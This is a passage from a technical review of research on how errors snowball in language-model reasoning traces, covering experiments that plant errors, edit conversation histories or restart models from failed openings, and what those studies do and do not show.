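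P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For a given average error rate, concentrating the risk in a few tokens doesn't by itself make a text more likely to be free of errors. The optimism comes from assuming that k grows more slowly than n, so that a text twice as long has fewer than twice as many decisions to get wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark. Reasoning traces may also contain more decisions per token than ordinary prose.

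Error rates can also rise as a task gets longer. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models permutation puzzles, in which every move has to be right. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, solved 78% of the puzzles that needed at least 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. If every ten moves carried the same risk, it should have solved 0.78³, or 47%, of the longer ones. But longer puzzles are also harder to plan, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Guo and colleagues also report that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely, which contradicts the assumption that errors are independent.

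*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches what this kind of dependence could do over a long trace. If earlier errors add to the current error rate in proportion to a coefficient c, the rate at step t is roughly

q·(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

where q is the rate at the first step. For q = 1% and c = 0.02, it would reach about 7% by step 100. These values are only an illustration, since the paper offers the formula as an intuition and doesn't fit c to data.

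The assumption of a constant r may matter even more. If r never changes, the model will recover from every error, given enough steps. But recovery may get harder as more text builds on the mistake. Suppose the chance of recovery is 10% at first and halves with each further step. Then the model would ever recover from only about 19% of its errors, and the chance of being on track would sink towards zero again. Experimenters can investigate how quickly r falls in practice by planting errors at different points in a trace.

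The value of r also depends on which model continues the prefix. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) examines a case in which a student model kept returning to the same mistaken step. When the teacher model it had learned from took over the unfinished traces, the teacher identified the mistake immediately and reached the correct answer, so the text already written didn't make recovery impossible.

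### Answering first and justifying afterwards

An early demonstration of real snowballing came from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, which both predate reasoning models, on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? (The answer was always yes.)
- Did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? (Always no.)
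- Does a list of 12 one-way flights connect two given cities? (Always no.)

These questions take several steps to work out, but the models usually answered before taking any. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's responses and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. On average, GPT-4 was wrong 83% of the time and ChatGPT 60%. The models then justified their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 stated that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685.

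Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about the supporting claim alone in a new session, such as whether 13 divides 9,677. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models therefore made most of these claims because they had already committed to an answer that required them, not because they lacked the knowledge.

The result for prime numbers is weaker than it looks, because a model biased towards "No" would deny both that 9,677 is prime and that 13 divides it, without knowing whether either claim is true. The other two sets avoid this problem because their wrong answer was "Yes" and recognising the false claim usually required a "No". GPT-4 still recognised 94% of its false claims about flights and 74% of those about senators.

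Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut the error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. The models no longer had to justify an answer given before any reasoning. But mistakes within the reasoning could still snowball. In 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers, and 123 of ChatGPT's 141, the model made a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about that claim separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrongly listed a third flight out of a city and then used that flight in its route.

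Reasoning models now routinely do this work before answering, so the original error rates are mostly of historical interest. The errors that remained after the prompt changed are closer to what can go wrong in a modern trace.

### False claims that follow false claims

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looks for snowballing in long factual answers and argues that it gets worse as models grow. The study compares each model with a stronger reference model. For any token x that the model might write next, their disagreement is

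δ = log p_model(x) − log p_reference(x)

It is positive when the model rates the token more highly than the reference does. Over all the tokens that the model might draw, weighted by their probabilities,

mean of δ² = (mean of δ)² + variance of δ

The mean of δ is the bias, or how much the model overrates its likely choices overall. Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk", and it is large when the amount of disagreement depends heavily on which token the software draws.

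Suppose a model gives a 50% chance each to the birth years 1912 and 1921, treated as single tokens, while the reference gives them 90% and 10%. Then δ is −0.59 for 1912 and 1.61 for 1921. The squared bias is 0.26 and the risk is 1.21, so most of the disagreement is risk. If the software draws 1921, that year becomes part of the prefix and the rest of the biography has to fit it.

The equation holds for any quantity with a mean and a variance, so it can't show that errors snowball. But it separates the model's uncertainty from something the model can't work out from its own probabilities. Both the uncertainty and the risk jumped around the start of the first false claim in an answer. The uncertainty halved within one token, while the risk took three to five tokens to halve. A model may therefore look confident again almost as soon as it has committed to a false claim.

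Chakrabarti measured snowballing itself by having Claude check each claim with web searches, then counting how often a false claim followed a true one and how often it followed another false one. The figures below cover only answers that contained both true and false claims, to reduce the effect of some topics being harder than others.

| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Relative risk |
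|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The relative risk rises steadily with model size, but the difference between the two rates doesn't. In models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, a false claim adds 20 or 21 percentage points to the chance that the next one is false. The relative risk keeps growing mainly because larger models make fewer false claims after true ones. These figures are good evidence that errors cluster, but much weaker evidence that they cluster more in larger models.

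The clustering may not be entirely causal either. Neighbouring claims tend to be about the same topic, and a model might have learned a lot about a politician's career but little about their childhood. It would then make several false claims in a row about the childhood even if none of them influenced the next.

A similar problem affects the finding that larger models start better but decline faster. On one set of prompts, the estimated share of false claims at the start of an answer was 63% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 11% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. By the end of the answer, the share had risen by 14% of its starting value in the smallest model and by 153% in the largest, to roughly 72% and 28%. The largest model was therefore more accurate at the end of its answers than the smallest was at the beginning. In percentage points, the rise was about 9 for the smallest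 model, 23 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 17 for the largest. The smallest model also had little room to get worse, because most of its claims were false from the start.

The two-state formula suggests that this decline and the clustering are partly separate effects. If "on track" means that the latest claim is true, Qwen3-8B has e = 0.29 and r = 0.50, and the influence of one claim is multiplied by 0.21 with each further claim. A false claim would then raise the chance of another by 21 percentage points at the next claim, but by only about 4 points at the one after. This effect fades too quickly to produce a decline over a whole answer, unless false claims have longer-lasting effects that the formula leaves out. The decline may also arise because models state the best-known facts first and then move on to more obscure ones.

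### Intervening on the risk

Chakrabarti also tried to reduce false claims by changing the token probabilities as the model wrote. The method ran the reference model alongside it to find places where the model gave unusually little weight to the reference's preferred token. Around those places, the method reduced the variance of δ without changing its mean. The share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models from three families, including a drop from 22% to 9% for Qwen3-14B.

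The answers stayed about as long and contained a similar number of claims, so the reductions didn't come just from shorter or sparser answers. Trying to increase the variance in the Qwen and OLMo models brought little or no benefit, which suggests that the direction of the change mattered. But Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and the Qwen and OLMo figures are based on only about 20 answers per model. The paper therefore describes the reductions as an upper bound.

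A second version, which changed only the words between one false claim and the next, prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. These figures overstate the effect, because the study selected cases in which the second claim was false without the intervention, and resampling that claim would have made it true in some of them. In the table above, half of Qwen3-8B's claims after a false one are true without the intervention, while the intervention prevented 33% to 39% of that model's second false claims.

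Because the method needs a stronger reference model at every step, the experiment also doesn't show that a model could recover on its own. The models that received the intervention had 1 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and all ran with thinking switched off. Factual prose also differs from a reasoning trace. A biography can contain a false birth year that no later sentence exposes, while a wrong intermediate result in a calculation may lead to a contradiction that the model can notice.

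### Editing the record of past answers

Sinha and colleagues tested more directly whether earlier errors cause later ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning and almost no knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But the chance that Qwen3-32B had made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns.

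The researchers then replaced the model's previous answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an error carried forward didn't count as a new one.

Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history contained no errors, so a long context does some damage by itself. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect with an error-free history. But accuracy fell in all of these models as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers set that share themselves, so this is causal evidence of snowballing, which Chakrabarti's counts of neighbouring claims can't provide.

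Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were continuing a pattern. A language model learns to produce text that fits its context, and in a conversation full of wrong totals, another wrong total fits best. The snowballing in Zhang's experiment was different because supporting one wrong answer required a particular false claim.

Models often repeat earlier mistakes when the question stays the same, which they can't simply do in a running total, where the right answer keeps changing. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice science questions after the user or the model had given wrong answers in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices matched one of those earlier mistakes. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even a wrong one.

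### Whether thinking removes the effect

When Sinha and colleagues switched on thinking in the Qwen3 models, the effect disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every answer in the history was wrong. The models' traces didn't refer to those answers.

This doesn't show that errors inside a trace are harmless, because the software deleted each trace before the next turn. The models saw a list of wrong totals without the reasoning behind them, so they could reason afresh each turn. When the researchers merely prompted Gemma 3 models to reason step by step and left flawed reasoning in the history, the models still got worse as the errors increased. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking. Removing older turns from the context worked better.

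Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that thinking often isn't enough to overcome a complete wrong solution in the context. They gave 11 reasoning models incorrect drafts written by other models and told them to verify the drafts before solving the problem. On difficult problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a single wrong draft cut the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 was much more robust. Across four sets of competition problems, its results ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 6.

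Recognising the error didn't always help. In runs where GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it solved only 28.5% of the AIME problems. Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered much better in such runs, and sometimes did better than with no draft. The researchers also compared solutions to a number puzzle step by step, and found that the models' new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong draft than attempts made without one.

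The two studies probably differ because the models had to ignore different things. A model can ignore a wrong total by doing the new calculation from scratch. A wrong solution to a hard problem also suggests an approach, which a model can keep even after rejecting the answer. A model that makes a mistake in the middle of its own trace is closer to the second situation, because its earlier reasoning is still in its context.

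## Experiments that plant an error in the trace

To find out what a mistake in the middle of a trace does, experimenters can take a correct trace, introduce an error into one step and let the model continue from there.

### How the design works

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. The model solves a problem, and the experimenters keep the trace only if the final answer is right.
2. They alter one step, using a simple program or another language model.
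3. They delete everything after that step.
4. The model continues from the altered step to a new final answer.
5. They compare the new answer with the original one.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) illustrates this with a problem about apples. The original step adds 3 apples to 5 and gets 8. The altered step adds 7 instead and gets 12. If the model continues with 8 and doesn't mention the error, that is a silent bypass. If it explicitly corrects the 7 to the 3 given in the problem, that is an open correction. If it continues with 12 and gets the answer wrong, the error has propagated.

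In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-5 wrote new traces that have an arithmetic error at the earliest plausible calculation and end right after it. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), which includes newer models such as GPT-5.2, also covers changes that aren't errors, such as removing steps or adding redundant ones.

Planting an error in the trace tests whether the written text constrains the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't depend on that step as written. Because the experimenters choose the errors, these experiments can't measure how often a model recovers from errors it would really make. Jia and Mu acknowledge that no model would spontaneously write some of their errors, such as a sudden announcement that "the answer is clearly (B)". *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) therefore distinguishes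 errors inserted by a program from errors that a model produced itself.

Models may also recover more easily from planted errors than from their own. The text before a planted error comes from a successful attempt, so the model's stored states reflect a correct understanding of the problem. A model that makes its own error may have misread the question several steps earlier. Keeping only correct traces also leaves out the problems the model usually gets wrong.

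Planted errors resemble some situations outside experiments. Jia and Mu mention wrong tool results, misleading documents that a model retrieves while reasoning, and traces that one agent passes to another.

### Does the answer depend on the trace?

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this design in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, where its traces averaged only four sentences. A second model rewrote one sentence of a trace to contain a mistake, which was plausible at least 80% of the time. The tested model then continued from that sentence.

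In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the altered trace had 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

Lanham and colleagues found that a planted mistake changed the model's answer 52% of the time on algebra problems and 7% of the time on easy science questions, averaged over the position of the mistake. Without a trace, the model answered 96% of the science questions correctly but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it may have relied on the trace more when it couldn't find the answer without one. However, a trace can also influence an answer without improving it. On a set of logic questions, planted mistakes changed 31% of answers, although writing a trace had raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

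This measure counts any change of answer, whether for better or worse. It also doesn't distinguish a model that corrects the mistake from one that ignores it.

### More propagation on harder tasks

Jia and Mu separate these outcomes. They tested three models on GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). They collected 7,691 correct traces with at least three steps from Google's Gemma-2-9B. They planted errors a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, which produced 21,238 continuations they could classify.

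They altered the trace in seven ways. On GSM8K, they changed a number or swapped an arithmetic operator. On MMLU and BBH, they confidently asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right one, reversed a conclusion, inserted a misleading analogy or denied a fact.

| Model | Tasks | Accuracy without planted errors | Propagation | Silent bypass | Open correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 94.5% | 1.6% |
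| | MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 41.5% | 36.3% |
| | BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 12.4% | 79.7% | 7.8% |
| | MMLU | 40.8% | 62.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% |
| | BBH | 40.1% | 65.5% | 17.7% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 5.1% | 83.9% | 10.9% |
| | MMLU | 52.4% | 2.7% | 51.3% | 46.0% |
| | BBH | 20.2% | 16.8% | 41.0% | 42.3% |

In Gemma and Llama, errors propagated more on the tasks that were harder for that model. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets, and more of its errors propagated.

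The BBH figure for Gemma is probably too high. Two people checked 35 BBH continuations that the scoring program had counted as propagation and found that 14 ended in the right answer. In a small random sample, human labelers found propagation in 6 of 25 BBH cases, while the program had counted 11. The human labelers found it in 4 of 27 cases on MMLU and 0 of 8 on GSM8K. The order of the benchmarks stays the same, but the gap between MMLU and BBH shrinks.

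A wrong answer after a planted error also doesn't prove that the error caused it. A model might fail after any disturbance if the question is near the limit of its ability. Jia and Mu therefore measured the share of tokens found only in the altered step that reappeared in the continuation. On every set of tasks, this share was higher when the error propagated than when the model bypassed it, but on MMLU and BBH it was very low in both cases (3.8% against 1.9% on MMLU).

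Across all tasks, 33.5% of errors propagated when planted a quarter of the way through the trace, compared with 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters. If a model had the same chance of recovery at every step, early errors should propagate least often, because they leave the most steps to recover. The opposite result suggests that an error becomes harder to undo once the model builds on it, or that correct steps before a late error protect the answer. These explanations are hard to separate because moving the error later adds correct steps before it and removes steps after it.

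### Task difficulty and type of error

Jia and Mu had altered numbers and operators only in GSM8K traces, so the increase from GSM8K to BBH could reflect the type of error instead of the difficulty of the task. They therefore tested the missing combinations on Gemma by planting false statements in GSM8K traces and altering numbers in traces for multistep arithmetic, a BBH task. The table gives the share of errors that propagated.

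| Type of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of error propagated more on the harder task. The size of the numerical change made little difference; adding 1 to a number did about as much damage as doubling it.

Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the type of error. In a statistical model of 28,584 continuations, they attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to type. But the table shows a 46-percentage-point difference between the two types of error on multistep arithmetic. Their statistical model can't separate difficulty from type at this level because its hardest category contained only altered numbers, so some of the variation attributed to difficulty is probably due to the type of error.

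The type of error seems to matter most when the error interferes with the work the task requires. Altered numbers did great damage in multistep arithmetic, but on two other BBH tasks, which involved logical expressions and counting objects, they propagated slightly less than false statements did.

The best evidence that difficulty affects propagation comes from within MMLU, where the question format and types of error stayed the same. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, although the global facts figure is based on only 54 continuations.

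### Ignoring an error or correcting it

The propagation figure doesn't depend on interpreting the text, because any wrong final answer counts as propagation. Telling a silent bypass from an open correction requires interpretation, and Jia and Mu mostly used another language model, Claude Haiku, to do it. When they tried four versions of Haiku's instructions on the 15,336 continuations that had recovered, the share classified as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

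In one borderline case, the planted error is the claim that "not(True)" evaluates to True. Gemma then uses the correct value, False, without mentioning the claim. Under the original instructions, this is an implicit correction, but the two human annotators counted such cases as bypasses because the text shows no sign that the model noticed the error.

The annotators labelled 500 continuations and agreed with each other on 97.4% of them. They classified 86 of the 119 supposed corrections as silent bypasses. The table above therefore overstates how often Gemma openly corrected an error, and many of its recoveries left no sign in the text.

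Jia and Mu also trained small classifiers on Gemma's internal states, the best of which predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether an error had propagated. They had less success using the states to change the outcome. Pushing the states along the direction that one classifier had learned had no clear effect. Pushing along eight directions at once, at the strongest setting, changed the outcome in only 14 of 57 cases of propagation.

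### A model that learned to reason

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a small model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU, it was less accurate than Gemma, but only 2.7% of the planted errors propagated. Jia and Mu suggest that reasoning training made it more likely to check its work.

However, Jia and Mu planted the errors in the solution that the model writes after its thinking section. By then, the model has usually worked out an answer, which may explain much of the resistance. They also kept only solutions with at least four steps, which left 1,603 continuations and removed many easy multiple-choice questions. The model's 38.5% accuracy on GSM8K was far below its published score of about 85%, which they attribute to always choosing the most likely next token instead of sampling. This comparison is therefore weak evidence about how reasoning models handle errors while thinking.

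### Starting from someone else's wrong thoughts

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, did intervene in the thinking section. They tested R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding problems. Each model had to continue from one of four kinds of opening:

- Uninformative thoughts are rambling phrases that contain nothing about the problem.
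- Irrelevant thoughts come from a trace about a completely different question.
- Misdirecting thoughts solve a slightly altered question, such as finding p(6) for one polynomial instead of p(8) for another.
- Incorrect thoughts address the right question but reach a wrong answer. They came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

When Yang and colleagues asked the models to judge these thoughts, most models recognised the uninformative, irrelevant and misdirecting ones. The larger models identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly. All the models had trouble recognising incorrect thoughts, and were better at solving the problems from scratch than at this.

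The models did not always recover from unhelpful thoughts, even when they could recognise them. Every kind of unhelpful opening lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. Irrelevant thoughts, incorrect thoughts and complete misdirecting thoughts were the most harmful.

When the opening was only the first tenth of an irrelevant trace, larger models often did worse than smaller ones. Among the R1-Distill models, the smallest was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. The s1.1 and EXAONE Deep families showed the same tendency.

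Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model with these short openings. In 28 of them, the model continued with the irrelevant line of thought. In 29, it rechecked its work at least once, but it only checked details within the current reasoning and never detected that it was answering the wrong question. This resembles the failed check in the shirt problem, where the model tested $48 using the same wrong base that had produced it.

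### A wrong step in the model's own trace

Other experiments found near-perfect recovery in most cases. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) object that Yang and colleagues used text that the tested model hadn't written. They instead altered each model's own correct trace, making seven kinds of changes at five points from 10% to 90% of the way through. The changes included wrong steps, invented facts, unrelated text and harmless rewording. The model then continued each altered trace eight times, and the main measure was whether most of the eight answers were correct.

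The nine models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, usually recovered, whatever the change. Larger models generally did better, and early changes did more damage. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five successive wrong steps, separated by some reasoning.

This result contradicts Yang's less directly than it seems to. A model that continues its own trace usually has correct reasoning about the right question in its context, whereas Yang's models had only the misleading opening. Von Recum and colleagues also used only problems that all nine models had solved, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that planted errors rarely propagate on problems that are easy for the model.

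Some of the planted errors may not have been errors. One problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is placed in front of it, and the study's published example of an incorrect step restates this condition correctly. A language model wrote the supposedly incorrect steps, so others may also be correct, which would make recovery look easier than it is. The invented facts are a better test if the rest resemble the one published example, which is clearly false. The models recovered from the invented facts about as well as from the supposedly incorrect steps.

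In the same study, models also continued each other's altered traces. QwQ-32B reached the right answer in most attempts for 97.1% of the traces begun by the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model did so for only 67.1% of the traces begun by QwQ-32B, slightly above its 65.3% on traces it had begun itself. Recovery therefore depended much more on which model continued the trace than on which model started it.

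Models usually needed more text to recover. In eight of the nine, a wrong step lengthened the trace by 9% to 32% on average. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote almost five times as much as before, but it also did so after a harmless step.

### "But wait, let me think again"

Models recover more often when the planted text ends with a phrase that expresses doubt. When Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" after incorrect thoughts and complete misdirecting thoughts, accuracy rose by 15 to 34 percentage points but still reached at most about half of what the models achieved without any planted text. With other kinds of planted text, the gains were only 2 to 13 points. Telling the models in the prompt to find and correct mistakes had almost no effect.

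Von Recum and colleagues planted errors in traces for logic problems and then added "Wait". This helped most when the planted text was the start of an unrelated trace, raising recovery by 20.5 points if the text was inserted early. When the planted text was a wrong step, the gain was at most about 1 point, probably because the recovery rate was already high.

The models also spontaneously expressed more doubt after most of the changes. Rewording a trace without changing its meaning instead cut the share of sentences expressing doubt from about 15% to 7%, and caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. This suggests that doubt helps models recover, but rewording also changes other features of the text. Traces that ended in a right answer contained only slightly more doubt than those that didn't.

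A word like "but" may also help a model recover without making it check anything. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave models that reason about pictures an opening thought that pointed to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell substantially in the open models, and adding "But I think" restored some of it. But when the opening thought pointed to the right answer, the same words lowered accuracy. The phrase seems to have worked partly by prompting the models to contradict whatever came before it.

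Closed models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, were less affected by the misleading thoughts. But the comparison isn't exact, because the researchers couldn't insert text into these models' reasoning and had to instruct them to begin with it. The open models sometimes gave a correct answer after a trace that had reached a different conclusion. These mismatches were most common in the models that kept the highest accuracy, so part of their apparent robustness came from giving answers that didn't follow from their written reasoning.

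### One altered digit

Conversely, a wrong result can override correct steps. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. They changed one digit of the final product, from 159,973,388,714,262 to 159,973,389,714,262, and left the calculation unchanged. Then they gave R1 the problem again with the altered trace, which they described as its previous thought.

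R1 redid the multiplication correctly up to the last addition, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082. The correct sum would have exposed the error, but R1 wrote down the altered product instead.

Other models made similar mistakes. Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the altered result in the word problems even when the prompt included a warning that the earlier thinking was wrong and should be ignored. The same warning helped R1 somewhat, and R1 gave the correct results when Cui and colleagues also made its answer begin with a sentence rejecting its earlier thinking. Models generally detected the error more often when more digits had changed.

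The experiment used only six word problems and a handful of long additions and multiplications. R1 gave no final answer to three of the word problems. The altered trace was part of the prompt, so the models began a new trace instead of continuing the old one. They may have accepted the result partly because the prompt presented it as their own. Self-correction benchmarks can test this by attributing the same error to the user or to the model.

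## Restarting models from their own wrong beginnings

To study errors that a model actually makes, researchers sample many attempts at a problem, pick one that ended in a wrong answer, and keep only its opening. They then have the model continue from that opening many times and compare its success rate with its rate when it starts from the question alone.

Restarting a model from its own wrong beginning is closer to real failure than planting an error, because the mistake may be one that no experimenter would think of planting, such as a sensible-looking strategy that can't work. But nobody has marked where the error is, and the opening may be sound if the model only went wrong later. These experiments therefore measure the average effect of openings that preceded a failure, not the effect of a known mistake.

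### Failed traces come mostly from hard problems

Suppose a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%. After 100 attempts at each, there are 10 failed traces from the easy problem and 90 from the hard one. Now suppose the openings have no influence at all, so that every continuation succeeds as often as a fresh start. The success rate across the failed traces would be

(10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.1) / 100 = 18%

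The bad openings do not lower accuracy. But fresh starts average 50% across the two problems, and comparing the restarts with that average would wrongly suggest a drop of 32 points.

A problem's difficulty alone can often predict whether a model's reasoning trace is right. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) analysed 192,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, pairing right ones with wrong ones. A score for the problem's difficulty, computed without using the trace, ranked the right trace higher in about 87% of pairs.

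The remedy is to compare attempts at the same problem. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), which also trains models on failed openings, tests recovery only on 131 questions that each of its five models sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

Token limits can distort the results too, because a continuation that reaches the limit before finishing counts as a failure. On one set of problems, Bulut raised the limit for fresh attempts from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. A 3-billion-parameter Ministral model then solved 79% of the problems, up from 0%, while a small Gemma model stayed at 10% to 12%. The Ministral model had mostly needed more tokens, whereas the Gemma model probably couldn't solve the problems.

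### The first 15% of a failed trace

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) sampled 32 answers to each 2024 AIME question from each of several reasoning models. For each model, it selected 10 questions with both right and wrong answers and kept the first 15% of one wrong trace per question. The model then continued each opening 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than from fresh starts. Using one opening per question kept hard questions from dominating, but each model's result rests on only 10 openings.

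One published example asks for the greatest number that is less than BD² for every rhombus ABCD with its corners on a given hyperbola and its centre at the origin. The answer is 480, the lower limit of BD². In the bad opening, the model wrote that it needed the upper limit. It later switched to the lower limit without help, but then made a different mistake and answered 80. That value would require BD to be horizontal and AC vertical, and a vertical line through the centre never meets this hyperbola.

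Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, ran a similar test that also included good openings. They had R1-Distill models produce four right and four wrong answers per problem on the AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept the first 15% of each answer and sampled eight continuations. Openings from wrong answers lowered accuracy by up to 27.5 points, and openings from right answers raised it by up to 20.2. Good openings still didn't guarantee success, as the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model in the peer study reached about 74% when it started from them.

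Sun and colleagues then added "wait" and "however" after the bad openings, which restored at most 9.2 points of accuracy. Yang and colleagues had gained more with a similar phrase after another model's incorrect or misdirecting thoughts. Those thoughts had lowered accuracy further, so there was more to regain. They also often contained a finished wrong answer, which gives the model something specific to check, whereas a poor opening may contain only an unpromising choice of method.

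The damage grows as researchers keep more of the failed trace. According to Sun and colleagues, the effect becomes clear once the opening includes 15% of the tokens and levels off at about 35%. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cuts failed traces of Qwen3-4B at ten evenly spaced points and samples 16 continuations from each. In the traces it presents, the success rate is high from the early cuts, then falls sharply and stays low, which looks more like one bad turn than a gradual decline. A wrong line of reasoning is hard to abandon by three quarters of the way through. In an example from *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), a model restarted at that point continues along much the same wrong line, though such a restart can end in a different wrong answer.

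### Sharing summaries between attempts

The peer study also tried to help models recover from bad openings by running several traces in parallel. At regular intervals, each trace pauses while the model summarizes its progress in at most 256 tokens, and the software passes some of these summaries to the other traces. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this method reduced the gap after a bad opening from 19.88 to 7.81 points.

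Sharing summaries helped even when all 16 parallel traces began with bad openings, raising accuracy from 28.75% to 41.88%. The openings this time were 30% of the average answer length. Presumably a few continuations found a better route, which the others could then follow.

But sharing helped about as much when nothing had gone wrong. It added 13 points to these bad openings, 13 points to good openings (from 74.38% to 87.50%), and up to 13 points to fresh starts on the whole AIME. The smaller gap may reflect a general benefit of comparing attempts rather than an ability to recover from bad openings.

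### Forcing an answer after the first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, instead left the traces intact. They defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively", forced the model to answer at that point, and called the step incorrect if the answer was wrong. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME questions and dropped the questions that the model always or never solved.

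For a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, this left 38 questions. Final accuracy was 40% lower on average when the first step was wrong. The drop was 43% on the hardest group of questions and 33% on the easiest. The same pattern appeared in other DeepSeek and Qwen models.

The paper says the phenomenon holds for five model families, but it supports this with a different kind of evidence, a comparison of each step's wording with that of the final solution. In the five models compared, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first step resembled the final solution most. Similar wording doesn't show that a wrong first step lowers accuracy, or by how much.

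The 40% figure is also correlational. Grouping questions by difficulty removes only part of the bias, because questions within a group still differ. A forced answer can be wrong simply because the model hasn't finished. The published example of an incorrect first step is unfinished rather than wrong. It concerns colouring the sides of a 2 × 2 grid of squares. The model correctly counts 12 sides, restates the rule and raises the option of treating the sides as nodes of a graph. The paper lists two mistakes. One is an unnecessary abstraction, and the other is the assumption that each square has two shared and two unshared sides, which is true.

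In a separate test, Liao and colleagues changed the opening by taking a model's own correct solution, altering the final number by 1 or 10, and inserting the solution at the start of a new trace, followed by "Alternatively". The 7-billion-parameter model then answered correctly in 28.5% of cases, compared with 94.8% when the number was right. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell only from 100% to 78.7%. The error was planted, much like the changed digit in Cui and colleagues' experiment.

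The paper's best evidence that openings matter comes from its method for saving computation. A reward model, trained to score reasoning, rated the first 512 tokens of 64 attempts at each problem. The researchers completed only the 16 highest-rated attempts and took a majority vote. Across six models, this vote was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than a vote among 16 unselected attempts. Both votes covered the same problems, so difficulty can't explain the difference. The gain is small, but majority voting already corrects for many individual failures.

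### Thinking traps

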